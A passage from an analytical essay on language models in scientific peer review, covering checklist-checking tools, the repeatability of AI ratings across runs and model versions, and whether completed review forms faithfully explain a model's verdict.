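This detection rate came with many false alarms. If every answer was a plain yes or no, GPT-4's 16 mistakes must have been 4 false answers it accepted and 12 true ones it rejected, so half of its 24 objections would have been wrong. Half of the 16 mistakes were on questions it could not answer from the text it received, for example because the information was in a figure.

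These rates are rough because they come from only 15 papers, and current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023. Even a model that found every false "yes" could not distinguish honest mistakes from lies by reading the paper.

### The NeurIPS 2024 Checklist Assistant

The first live test at a conference came the following year, when Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered NeurIPS authors a tool that would check their answers before they submitted (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). Participation was voluntary, and reviewers never saw the results.

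The tool extracted the text from each PDF and called GPT-4 separately for each of the 15 questions then on the checklist. Each call included the question, its official guidelines, the authors' answer and justification, and the paper with its appendices. The tool cut papers off after 15,000 words and did not check figures, tables or external links.

GPT-4 looked for discrepancies between the answer and the paper, suggested improvements, and gave a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor improvements or 0 for critical issues. Goldberg and colleagues worried that the model would be too harsh, so they showed authors only two categories. A score of 1 appeared as green, meaning no significant concerns, and both lower scores appeared as orange, meaning that something needed improvement.

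One of their examples concerns the question about licences, which asks whether the authors credited the creators of existing code, data and models, and whether they stated and respected the licences and terms of use. The authors had answered "yes" and explained that they had used and cited two algorithms for assigning reviewers. This justification addresses only the first part of the question.

GPT-4 first reported no discrepancy between the justification and the paper, then reported that it couldn't find detailed citations for the algorithms, or their licences or terms of use. The comment about licences was useful because the authors had answered "yes" to something their justification didn't mention. But an author who read only the first sentence would have thought the answer was fine. GPT-4 also could not check whether the authors had respected the terms.

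### What authors thought of it

The tool received 234 submissions, including some resubmissions of the same paper, and authors completed 78 follow-up surveys. Over 70% of respondents found the tool useful, and a similar share planned to change their paper or checklist. The share who found it useful was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who had expected to.

Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. Authors often said that GPT-4 had asked for information that was already in the paper. In one case, it treated a thought experiment as a real experiment and requested more detail about the setup. In another, it treated a paper as involving human participants because the paper discussed interpretability, meaning how well people can understand a model.

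Every submission had at least 8 of its 15 answers marked as needing improvement, and more than half had 12 or more. This may be acceptable in a tool that gives authors suggestions, but it would be of little use to a conference trying to find untruthful answers, because warnings on every paper don't show which authors to question.

The tool also seems to have improved checklists more than papers. When authors described their planned changes, 14 said they would write better justifications, 6 would add details about experiments, data or computing, and 2 would correct a wrong answer. Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, and in 39 of these they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before.

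### Unsupported justifications

Longer justifications are an improvement only if they are true, and the tool was bad at detecting false ones. Goldberg and colleagues tested it with improved justifications for unchanged papers, and average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described things that were not in the papers, and the tool still gave them the top score.

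The tool was meant for authors who wanted help and would gain nothing by deceiving it, but the result matters for conferences that might use a similar tool to enforce their rules. GPT-4 had the whole paper, but it sometimes used the authors' description instead of looking for the evidence. A conference that relied on its scores would reward authors for writing convincing justifications.

### Hiding the authors' answers

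One way to avoid this problem is to have the model complete the checklist without seeing the authors' answers. Simeonova (2026) tested this on 80 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024 in *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. She removed the authors' checklists from the PDFs and had Gemini 3 Flash answer all 16 questions, citing evidence for each answer. Five people also completed the checklist, each for 20 papers.

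The model gave the same answer as the human annotators 85% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.58. That average leaves out two questions with a kappa of zero, and including them would lower it to 0.50. Agreement varied widely between questions:

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental settings | 99% | 0.93 |
| Assumptions and proofs | 95% | 0.90 |
| Ethics approval | 98% | 0.74 |
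| Statistical significance | 79% | 0.64 |
| Access to data and code | 81% | 0.57 |
| Documentation of new assets | 68% | 0.42 |
| Effects on society | 60% | 0.35 |
| Licences | 40% | 0.12 |
| Accuracy of the claims | 99% | 0.00 |

Simeonova says agreement is high on some questions because the answers are usually explicit in the paper. But agreement on the proof question is not evidence that the model can tell a correct proof from a wrong one. The question is whether every theoretical result has a "complete (and correct) proof", and annotators with 20 papers each are unlikely to have verified every proof. A paper without theory gets "N/A", so much of the agreement may be about whether the paper contained any theory.

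The result for licences is misleading in the opposite way. The model usually answered "no" unless the paper named a licence, while the annotators often accepted a citation to the work that introduced the dataset or code. Under the official guidelines, authors should name the licence for each asset. The model followed this rule more closely than the annotators did, yet its answers count as errors in the comparison.

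The model required most papers to discuss their effects on society but accepted a brief discussion. The annotators required one less often, but when they did, they wanted it to cover both positive and negative effects. For new assets, the model tended to answer "yes" if the paper had any link to a repository, although it could not open the link to check whether anything was there.

A conference could check truthfulness by comparing the model's answers with the authors' and asking a person to look at the differences. The thesis did not test this, but its results suggest how many false alarms to expect. If the annotators were always right and every author had answered as they did, a model that got 15% of 16 questions wrong would still disagree with the authors on an average of 2.4 answers per paper. More than half of those disagreements would come from the questions on licences, effects on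 society and new assets.

The thesis also gives little evidence of how many false answers such a comparison would catch. All the papers had been accepted, so nearly every answer to some questions was "yes". This is why agreement on the accuracy of the claims could be 99% while kappa was zero. Only five papers had more than one annotator, so it is unclear how often people would have agreed with one another.

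Two other tools have produced broadly similar results on reporting checklists. *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) reports 88% accuracy on individual items, using a system that runs on an ordinary processor and takes about 12.5 seconds per manuscript. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) used a model to complete a reproducibility checklist for papers from a conference in that field, and the model's agreement with human assessment was 0.67.

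### Rewriting the questions

Rewriting a question might help when a model and a person disagree because they read it differently. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GRoLTS, a checklist for studies that group people by how they change over time. Such a study might separate patients who recover quickly after trauma from those whose symptoms last for years.

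Five models answered the original 21 yes/no questions for 38 post-traumatic stress disorder studies that experts had already assessed. For each question, a search program first selected the ten most relevant passages of the study. The model then had to explain its reasoning, quote its evidence and answer.

In many disagreements, the language models accepted incomplete reporting. One question asked whether the study reported the size of each group for every statistical model it had tried. The language models often found the sizes for one or two statistical models and answered "yes", while the experts answered "no" because the others were missing. On a similar question about plots, the language models matched the experts only about 10% of the time.

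van der Kuil and colleagues revised the checklist after consulting eight experts. They split the question about group sizes in two, one for the final statistical model and one for all the models tested. They added examples to vague questions, such as which tests count as information about a variable's distribution. They also removed four questions, including the one about plots. The new version had 19 questions, and agreement on the same 38 studies rose for every language model:

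| Kappa | Original checklist | Revised checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and human | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and human | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen Next 80B and human | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 30B and human | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Magistral Small and human | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| All six raters together | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The last row uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. Five of the six raters are language models, so ten of the fifteen possible pairs contain no human. The other rows are better evidence that the models moved closer to people. On studies of school achievement and adolescent delinquency, agreement among all raters was similar with the revised checklist (0.60 and 0.61), but there was no comparison with the original version.

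Part of the improvement must come from removing questions that the models answered badly, which raises average agreement without making any question clearer. The researchers also converted the experts' old answers on the 38 studies to fit the new questions rather than having the experts reassess the studies, and this conversion may have introduced errors.

Higher agreement on individual questions did not always improve the overall ranking of studies. A study's GRoLTS total is its number of "yes" answers. After the revision, the Spearman correlation between model and human totals rose for four of the five models but fell from 0.63 to 0.41 for GPT-5 mini.

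The same approach could still improve the NeurIPS checklist, where several questions combine separate issues. "Does the paper name a licence for every existing dataset it uses?" would leave less room for interpretation than the current question. But disagreement can also come from the models' mistakes. The original question about group sizes was reasonably clear, and the models failed to check every case.

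### What the paper can and cannot settle

Better wording can't supply evidence that is missing from the paper. Many of the NeurIPS questions have one part that a careful reader can settle from the text and another that needs judgement or outside evidence:

| Topic | What the text can settle | What needs more than the text |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Does the paper name them? | Did the authors respect the terms? |
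| Data and code | Does the paper give a link and instructions? | Does the code run and produce the reported results? |
| Computing resources | Does the paper state the hardware and running time? | Are the stated figures true? |
| Ethics approval | Does the paper mention it? | Did a review board grant it? |
| Statistical significance | Are there error bars, and does the paper explain them? | Did the authors choose a suitable method and calculate it correctly? |
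| Effects on society | Does the paper discuss both benefits and harms? | Does it cover the ones that matter? |

For proofs, the evidence is usually in the paper, but finding a proof is much easier than verifying it. Models can do some of this verification. The AAAI-26 system found most of the planted correctness faults, though these also included errors outside proofs. In a separate part of their 2023 study, Liu and Shah planted errors in 13 short papers, and GPT-4 found the error in 7. The six papers where it missed the error all lacked a complete proof of the false claim. A model's "yes" to the NeurIPS question is therefore hard to interpret unless the output also indicates whether the model worked through the proof or only found one.

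Checking whether code works requires running it. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an AI agent run the code for 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference. The papers' authors completed a more specific checklist than the one at NeurIPS. For every table or figure with experimental results, they gave the command that should reproduce it, the expected output and running time, and how much the numbers might vary. They also stated whether the submitted materials could reproduce all, part or none of the result.

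Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case. In it, a paper's table gives RMSEs of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, and the authors declare that their code reproduces these to within 0.001. The code runs but produces 0.64 and 0.36, which are the squares of the values in the table, so it has left out the square root. A model that read only the paper would have no reason to doubt the authors' answer.

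Of the 133 tables and figures in the real audit, 48 passed the agent's check and 85 failed. The agent judged that 68 of the 85 failures required no action from the authors. Data might be private, for example, or an experiment might take too long to repeat, and the authors may have said so in advance. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of a false answer. Passing doesn't rule out a problem either, since three of the 48 successful checks revealed something to clarify or repair.

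After human review, the conference raised 20 issues about ten papers, including missing code, errors when the code ran, and differences between the code and the paper. Their authors corrected the code, supplied more material or explained what they had meant to provide. Reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, although they could not always confirm that the full result was reproducible.

The authors' statements influenced this agent too. When Dong and colleagues repeated the ten-paper audit with blank checklists, the agent sometimes inspected or ran different code and made different requests. Relying on authors is less risky here than it was for the Checklist Assistant, because the agent can test a claim that the code reproduces a table. When it can't run the full experiment, the conference still has to trust part of the authors' answer.

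## Does a fixed form make AI reviews repeatable?

A language model can fill in the same form twice and give the same paper two different ratings. Different models, or two versions of one model, might also rate a paper differently. A model that gives a paper the same rating on every run could still judge some papers more strictly than others. A form might help with all of these problems because it gives every model the same questions and the same scale.

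### Why the same paper gets different ratings

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that when the model reaches the rating field, the probabilities are 70% for a 6, 20% for a 7 and 10% for a 5. Two runs would agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), but ten runs would all agree only about 3% of the time.

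A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With T = 0.5, the probability of a 6 rises from 70% to 91%, and ten runs would all agree 38% of the time.

A random difference in wording early in the review can change which weaknesses the model lists, and that list then affects the rating. Ratings can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the most likely token, because servers process several requests together and the resulting small rounding differences can change which token ranks first.

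### How often a model repeats its own rating

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026). According to Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026), Yang's team had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. They collected nearly 14,000 reviews, which implies about seven models. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave ten identical ratings to 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of papers received ten ratings within one point of each other.

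Voss's argument that reviewers can't be doing their job if their rating of the same paper moves from 6 to 7 within a week seems too harsh, because a single odd rating out of ten is enough for a paper to count as inconsistent. Suppose GPT-6 Sol's ratings for the 43.5% of papers it rated inconsistently were always split between two neighbouring scores. If nine runs gave one score and one gave the other, 20% of all pairs of runs on those papers would differ, and if the runs split evenly, 56% would. Across all 200 papers, two runs would therefore differ between 9% and 24% of the time.

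Human reviewers differ much more. Based on the ICLR 2024 figures from Arbuzov and colleagues, two reviewers of the same paper typically differ by √(2 × 2.18), or about 2.1 points. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer put them in the same order only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

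But this comparison favors the models, because it sets repeated runs of one model against reviews by different people. The human equivalent would be the same people reviewing a paper again after forgetting it. Some human disagreement also reflects useful differences in expertise, whereas differences between identical runs of a model are only noise.

How much a one-point change matters depends on the paper and on how the conference uses the rating. If 6 is the lowest rating that favours acceptance, a move from 5 to 6 changes the recommendation, but a move from 2 to 3 does not. When the model is one of four reviewers, a one-point change in its rating moves the average by 0.25, which matters only for papers very close to the cutoff. If a conference used the model's rating alone to decide which papers get an extra reviewer, any change that crossed the threshold would change whether the paper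 got one.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models fill in the official ICLR 2027 form, on which ratings of 1 and 2 favour rejection and ratings of 3 and 4 favour acceptance. When Guo ran four models a second time on a sample of 24 papers, between one and five papers, depending on the model, switched between a rating that favoured rejection and one that favoured acceptance.

### Rating papers or ranking them

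A designer can show a model two papers and ask which is better, instead of asking for a rating. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* compared the two approaches using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which was given only each paper's title and abstract.

In the direct version, the model rated each paper from 1 to 10. Three runs on 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions had a test-retest ICC of 0.417, so less than half of the variation in the ratings came from differences between papers. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, and a standard formula predicts by how much:

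ICC of an average of k runs = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

This gives 0.68 for three runs and 0.78 for five. On a smaller sample of 232 papers, averaging five runs also raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.396 for a single run to 0.482.

The ranking version used Elo, a system from chess. Each paper has a score that rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses, and an unexpected result moves the scores more. A paper gains 16 points for beating one with an equal score, but only about 3 for beating one that was 400 points behind. With the same number of model calls as five direct ratings, Elo reached a correlation of 0.410, so averaged ratings ordered the papers better.

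Elo seemed far better at catching weak papers, though. Among the papers that human reviewers had rated below 6 on average, it gave 66.4% a score below 6, while a single direct rating did so for only 4.3%. This was because 97% of the direct ratings were between 6 and 8. Averaging more runs wouldn't fix this, because it only cancels errors that vary from run to run, and the model's ratings were consistently too high.

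Human reviewers rated 59.5% of all submissions below 6. When the researchers set each method's cutoff to reject the same share, kappa for direct rating rose from 0.004 to 0.112, compared with 0.079 for Elo. Elo's earlier advantage came at least partly from how the researchers had stretched its scores to fill the scale from 1 to 10. Neither method was good enough to make decisions, since rejecting every paper would have been more accurate.

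The study could not calculate the same ICC for Elo, so it doesn't show which method is more repeatable. Comparisons can change between runs. Yagubyan repeated comparisons 50 times each on 29 general tasks with two small OpenAI models, and the models' preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average.

### With and without a form

None of these experiments compared the same model with and without a review form. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) came closest. It tested AIPR, a commercial reviewing system that Georgantas founded and runs. In AIPR, GPT-5.4 reads the paper with a rubric of about 2,200 words and scores five qualities from 0 to 100. It then audits its own comments using a literature search, and a program calculates the overall score as a weighted average of the five. For comparison, GPT-5.4 was given the same PDF and a one-paragraph prompt asking for a single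 score from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of explanation.

Georgantas ran AIPR and the short prompt repeatedly on each of ten papers. The standard deviation of the scores for one paper was typically 0.7 points with AIPR and 2.8 with the short prompt. The difference was consistent across the papers and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014), but the rubric may not be its cause.

First, averaging five scores in itself reduces noise. If the random errors in the five scores were independent and each as large as the error in the single score, AIPR's weights would cut the standard deviation from 2.8 to about 1.5. The errors are probably not fully independent, so the real reduction would be smaller.

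Second, AIPR's scores fall in a narrow range. The lowest score among the 100 papers in the main comparison was 58, and a cutoff of 60 would have accepted nearly all of them. Dividing every score by four would also divide the standard deviation by four without making papers any easier to tell apart on a second run. An ICC would account for the narrow range. Georgantas acknowledges giving up spread for stability, and argues that a steady score is easier for a reviewer to act on.

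Given one accepted and one rejected paper, AIPR scored the accepted one higher 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the short prompt, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

A proper test of the form would have one model review the same papers under two conditions, with the same tools and rating scale. The model would write a free report and a rating in one condition, and complete the form and give a rating in the other. It would repeat each review many times, and the researchers would compare the ICCs. A third condition could calculate the rating from the criterion scores, to show how much of any improvement comes from averaging.

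### From rubric items to a verdict

Breaking a judgement into small questions can make each answer more repeatable but the final verdict less repeatable. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked scientists what a follow-up to one of their own papers would have to achieve, and turned the requirements into rubrics. AI agents wrote the follow-up papers and GPT-6 Astra graded them. Under the strict rule, a submission had to pass every item, so a different grade on one item could change the verdict. Lee and colleagues averaged four gradings of each item, which reduces the noise.

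An invented example shows why this is necessary. Suppose a good submission should pass all 30 items on a rubric, and the model wrongly fails each item 2% of the time. Two gradings would agree on about 96% of the items. But the submission would pass all 30 in about 55% of gradings (0.98³⁰), so two gradings would agree on the verdict only about half the time.

Lee and colleagues also used a more lenient rule that required a submission to pass 90% of the items. Under that rule, the submission in the example could fail three items and still pass, and it would pass in more than 99% of gradings. A conference that rejects papers for a single failed checklist item should therefore expect many accidental rejections, unless somebody checks each failure.

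If a poor submission clearly fails ten items, small errors on the others won't change the verdict. None of the 135 submissions in the study passed every item, so a grader that failed them all without reading them would have been consistent and correct.

### Different models and new versions

Different models can disagree far more than two runs of one model. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Four of them each rated at least 80% of the papers a weak accept or higher, while the other two did so for 7% and 17%. Adjusting each model's average rating could correct for this difference in leniency, but not for their disagreement about which papers were better. The Spearman correlation between two models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

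A conference could avoid these differences by always using the same model, but companies replace their models every few months. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Guo gave the first and last of them the same form, instructions and 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. Opus 4.6 rated 62% of the papers 3 or 4, and Opus 5.5 rated only 10% that high. 95 papers moved from the accept side to the reject side, and none moved the other way. Two Google models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, differed about as much on 60 papers (68% and 15%). Guo also cites an audit of essay scoring that found similar shifts.

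Clearer instructions did not make ratings consistent between models. When the prompt said that only about the top 30% of submissions should receive a 3 or 4, Opus 4.6 gave those ratings to 92% of the papers in a small sample, and Opus 5.5 gave them to 12%.

The later version, Opus 5.5, also wrote harsher reviews. Guo had another model rewrite the reviews as neutral lists, and Opus 5.5's lists had a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the paper's text supported a similar share of the weaknesses in both sets of lists (83% and 87%). The form asks for critical weaknesses, but each version has to decide which weaknesses are critical.

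The two versions agreed more about which papers were stronger. Guo also asked them to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions, and on 57 papers their estimates had a correlation of 0.73. When each version accepted its own top 30%, they made the same decision on an average of 46.5 out of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings. A conference that changes versions could therefore reset the cutoff, but it would still accept some different papers, since the two versions shared only about 12 of the roughly 17 papers each selected.

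### The same standard for every paper

A model may make the same mistake every time, so repeated runs can't show whether it treats comparable papers alike. To test this, researchers need papers of similar quality that differ in something that should not matter.

Guo found one possible example by comparing papers with the same human ratings. In a sample of 1,000 ICLR 2027 submissions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra placed papers first posted online from July 2026 onwards about five percentile points higher than older ones. Human ratings are only a rough guide to quality, so the newer papers may really have been better. But the pattern also appeared in smaller samples with four other models.

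Recognising a paper may also affect a model's recommendation. Opus 4.6 wrote in its reviews that it recognised 11 of 39 ICLR 2026 papers, and it recommended accepting all 11, including three that the conference had rejected and one that its authors had withdrawn. Guo expected it to accept about five, based on its ratings of similar papers whose reviews contained no such statement. Opus 5.5 wrote that it recognised 14 papers and recommended accepting five, the number expected.

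A form could make such problems easier to notice if the model had to state whether it recognised the paper, as Guo's did. It would not stop the model from being more generous to papers it recognised.

### Perfectly repeatable and useless

A reviewer can be completely consistent without assessing anything. Suppose two reviewers each rate five papers twice, and we somehow know what the papers deserve:

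| Paper | Deserved rating | Reviewer A, both times | Reviewer B, first time | Reviewer B, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Reviewer A repeats every rating and B repeats only one out of five, so A is perfect and B is poor by the Auckland measure. But A gives every paper the same rating, which doesn't help an area chair choose between them, while B separates the weak papers from the strong ones both times. The ICC shows this difference better. It is about 0.87 for B and undefined for A, because with no variation in A's ratings the formula gives zero divided by zero.

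*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AgentReview, a system whose scoring rubric closely follows ICLR's. AgentReview's scores were mostly between 4 and 6, and they did not distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. To prevent inflated scores, the prompt tells the system not to give a 7 or higher before the authors have replied, unless the paper is exceptional. The researchers suspect this instruction is the cause.

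In Guo's study, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of 24 papers a 2 on a four-level scale. They also gave a 1 or 2 in 34 of their 40 reviews of papers that had won awards at major conferences. The models could tell papers apart to some extent, but the four-level scale was too coarse to show it. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper from ICLR 2026, their ratings identified the accepted paper no better than chance, while their percentiles did so 66% and 72% of the time.

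Human ratings and past decisions are also imperfect tests of validity. Guo registered predictions for ICLR 2027 ahead of the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026. The models therefore could not have memorized the results, but the decisions could still be wrong.

### When AI reviewers agree with one another

AI reviewers that make the same recommendation may all be right, or they may share the same mistake. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and found what they call a hivemind effect, in which AI reviews were too similar both on the same paper and across different papers. The similarity across papers is especially worrying because it suggests that some criticisms are generic and would fit almost any submission.

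Shared errors limit what a conference can gain from adding reviewers. If n equally good reviewers make errors with a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Eight reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent reviewers, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3. Repeated runs of the same model share all of its fixed biases, so averaging them removes only the random error.

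Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Together, the eight reviews still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

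Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chairs. When the models read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference had used them to make its decisions. Still, the results show that a unanimous vote by nine models is weaker evidence than it seems.

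The same problem affects attempts to repeat the NeurIPS consistency experiments with language models. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the two-committee design and concluded that their AI reviewing system was reliable. Two human committees that agree have usually reached the same view from different knowledge and habits. Two AI committees running on the same model are more like one person reviewing a paper twice, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the decision was right.

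Forms may make reviews more similar, because shared questions can account for part of the agreement between two completed forms. One way to check is to delete a field from the reviews and measure the overlap again. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) did this with the field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, which only ICLR's 2023 form had. A conference that wants independent opinions may need to give each AI reviewer different questions.

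## Does a completed form explain the verdict?

A model that gives a paper the same rating every time may still give misleading reasons for it. A completed form always records which questions the model received and how it answered them. It also justifies the verdict if the answers support it. But it is a faithful explanation only if the reasons on the form are the ones that produced the verdict. If an employer rejects an applicant for being too old but writes that the applicant can't use a spreadsheet, the written justification may be true, but it isn't why the applicant was rejected.

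*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) draws this distinction for LLM judges that rank summaries of a text. An explanation is faithful if it reflects exactly the features of the texts that determined the ranking. The usual formal condition is:

Pr(ranking | features, explanation) = Pr(ranking | features)

Once we know which features mattered to the ranking, the explanation should add no information about it. This condition isn't enough, because a judge that wrote the same empty sentence every time would meet it. It is also hard to test, since nobody can directly see which features mattered. As a more practical test, the paper proposes changing something irrelevant, such as a label, and checking whether the ranking or the explanation changes. If either does, the judge is responding to something it shouldn't, but a judge that passes could still misreport which parts of the text mattered.

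### Tracing a rating back to the paper

Suppose a model uses the NeurIPS form to review a paper about predicting which patients will return to hospital. An area chair who wants to know why the rating is low can follow it back to a sentence in the paper:

| Part of the review | Invented example | How the link to the row above could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3 out of 6 | |
| Criterion score | 2 out of 4 for quality, and 3 for everything else | The model gives other papers with the same four scores a 5 |
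| Comment | "The authors trained each model only once, so the improvement may be due to chance." | The same review praises the paper's thorough experiments |
| Passage | "We train each model with one random seed." (section 4.2) | Section 4.2 describes a pilot study, and the main results use ten seeds |

In a free-form report, the area chair might have to guess which of several criticisms had lowered the rating. In this form, the quality score points to the experiments. But the explanation could still be unfaithful even if every part of the form is consistent with the others. For example, awkward English may have lowered the quality score, and the model may then have listed the first technical fault it found.

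### Checking the links

One way to check whether the scores fit the comments is to hide the scores and try to predict them from the comments. This works only if the comments are specific. *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews* (2023) offers a way to measure how specific they are. Annotators mark each claim in a review and any evidence for it, then rate the whole review from 1 to 5. A review gets a 1 if nearly all its claims are vague and unsupported.

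A conference can check whether the overall rating fits the criterion scores by learning from past reviews how reviewers usually weight the criteria, as Kitch and Shah did, and looking for ratings far from what those weights predict. A good fit is not always a good sign, because the criterion scores and the rating will also fit together perfectly if a single impression of the paper determines them all.

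In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) had GPT-4o-mini summarise the findings, conclusions and results of papers and point to the passage behind each summary. It chose the wrong passage in 12% of the samples they checked. They then required the model to quote the exact text and give the paragraph number. A program can easily confirm that a quotation appears in the paper, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the comment.

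King and Worthington ran a large test of this kind, searching reviews for claims that the manuscript contradicted, and the AI reviews did better than the human ones. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, offers reviewers a tool called REVAS that comments on their drafts. A feature that checks a review against the paper is in beta testing at a few venues.

A system that works in stages can save its intermediate reports. Biswas and colleagues used such reports to tell that AAAI's final reviews had dropped some correct findings.

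### Changing one thing in the paper

These checks can expose a bad justification, but only an experiment can show whether a reason affected the score. In the invented example, a researcher could edit the paper to report ten seeds, then rerun the review. If the single seed was the real reason for the 2, the quality score should rise and the clarity score should stay the same.

In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024. They made three altered versions of each paper. One exaggerated its novelty, one left out essential details of the method, and one had typos and disorganised text. GPT-4o then scored contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4.

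Leaving out details of the method caused a statistically significant drop in the presentation score but not in the soundness score. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mistook a soundness problem for a presentation problem. This seems too strong, because the average change in the presentation score rounds to 0.00 points. It's also debatable which score should fall, since NeurIPS, for one, counts giving enough detail to reproduce the results as part of clarity. The more worrying result is that no criterion score moved by more than 0.03 points on average, whatever the researchers did to the paper.

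When GPT-4o acted as an area chair and gave only an overall score, changing a positive recommendation in the reviews to a strong rejection lowered that score by an average of 1.65 points. The drop was 0.58 when GPT-4o also wrote brief justifications and 0.01 when it scored each criterion separately. Scoring the criteria may have made it rely less on the reviewer's recommendation. But with separate scores, no change to the paper, the reviews or the authors' reply moved the average overall score by as much as 0.1 points, so the score may have stopped responding to changes in general.

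Dycke and Gurevych looked at whole reviews. They had a model create 391 flawed versions of 133 accepted papers by breaking the logic that connects results, conclusions and claims. For example, one edit turned a claim to outperform certain earlier methods into a claim to outperform all existing models. Another 540 versions had only cosmetic changes, such as different spelling or layout.

If an AI reviewer notices the flaws, its reviews of the flawed versions should on average contain more comments about soundness, fewer positive statements and a lower rating. None of the tested systems showed a significant difference on any of these measures between flawed versions and versions with only cosmetic changes. Adding a conference's guidelines to the prompt didn't help. The test could have detected an effect, because it easily detected one for a simulated reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered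 its rating.

The study used older models. No human reviewers took the test, so some of the flaws may have been too subtle for anyone to notice. Newer models with more specific instructions may do much better, since the AAAI-26 system found most of the story faults planted in its benchmark, although that benchmark had no scores to test.

The cosmetic changes had a surprisingly large effect on the reasons. Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of an original paper with reviews of its cosmetically changed versions and found that the two shared only 27% to 57% of their distinct statements, depending on the system. A model matched the statements and made some mistakes. A completed form therefore gives one of several sets of reasons that the reviewing system might have given for nearly the same paper.

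### One impression behind several scores

A halo effect, in which one impression shapes all the criterion scores, also makes the chain less informative. Sunkavalli measured this effect in *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), an audit of essay scoring. Twelve models each scored 977 essays three times. The essays were practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which grades essays on five criteria worth up to 200 points each. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data.

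Good essays tend to score well on everything, so a correlation between criterion scores isn't evidence of a halo. Sunkavalli first used a statistical model to account for what ought to affect a score. In simplified form:

score = quality of the essay − severity of the grader − difficulty of the criterion + remainder

The halo measure is the average correlation between the remainders on different criteria. Suppose the statistical model predicts 120 points on every criterion for two essays, and a grader gives the first essay 160 on all five criteria and the second 80. The remainders are then +40 on every criterion for the first essay and −40 for the second. They rise and fall together, as we would expect if one impression had determined all five scores. The correlation would be lower if the grader had given each essay a mixture of 80s and 160s.

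The average for the twelve models was 0.264, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The planned comparison was with trained human raters, whose average was 0.148. But the humans had scored different essays, in English and on different criteria. Sunkavalli later had the models score those English essays too and analysed their scores together with the human ones, which reversed the result:

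| Comparison | Models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria | 0.264 (average) | 0.148 (average) |
| Same essays, first set | 0.19 (median) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
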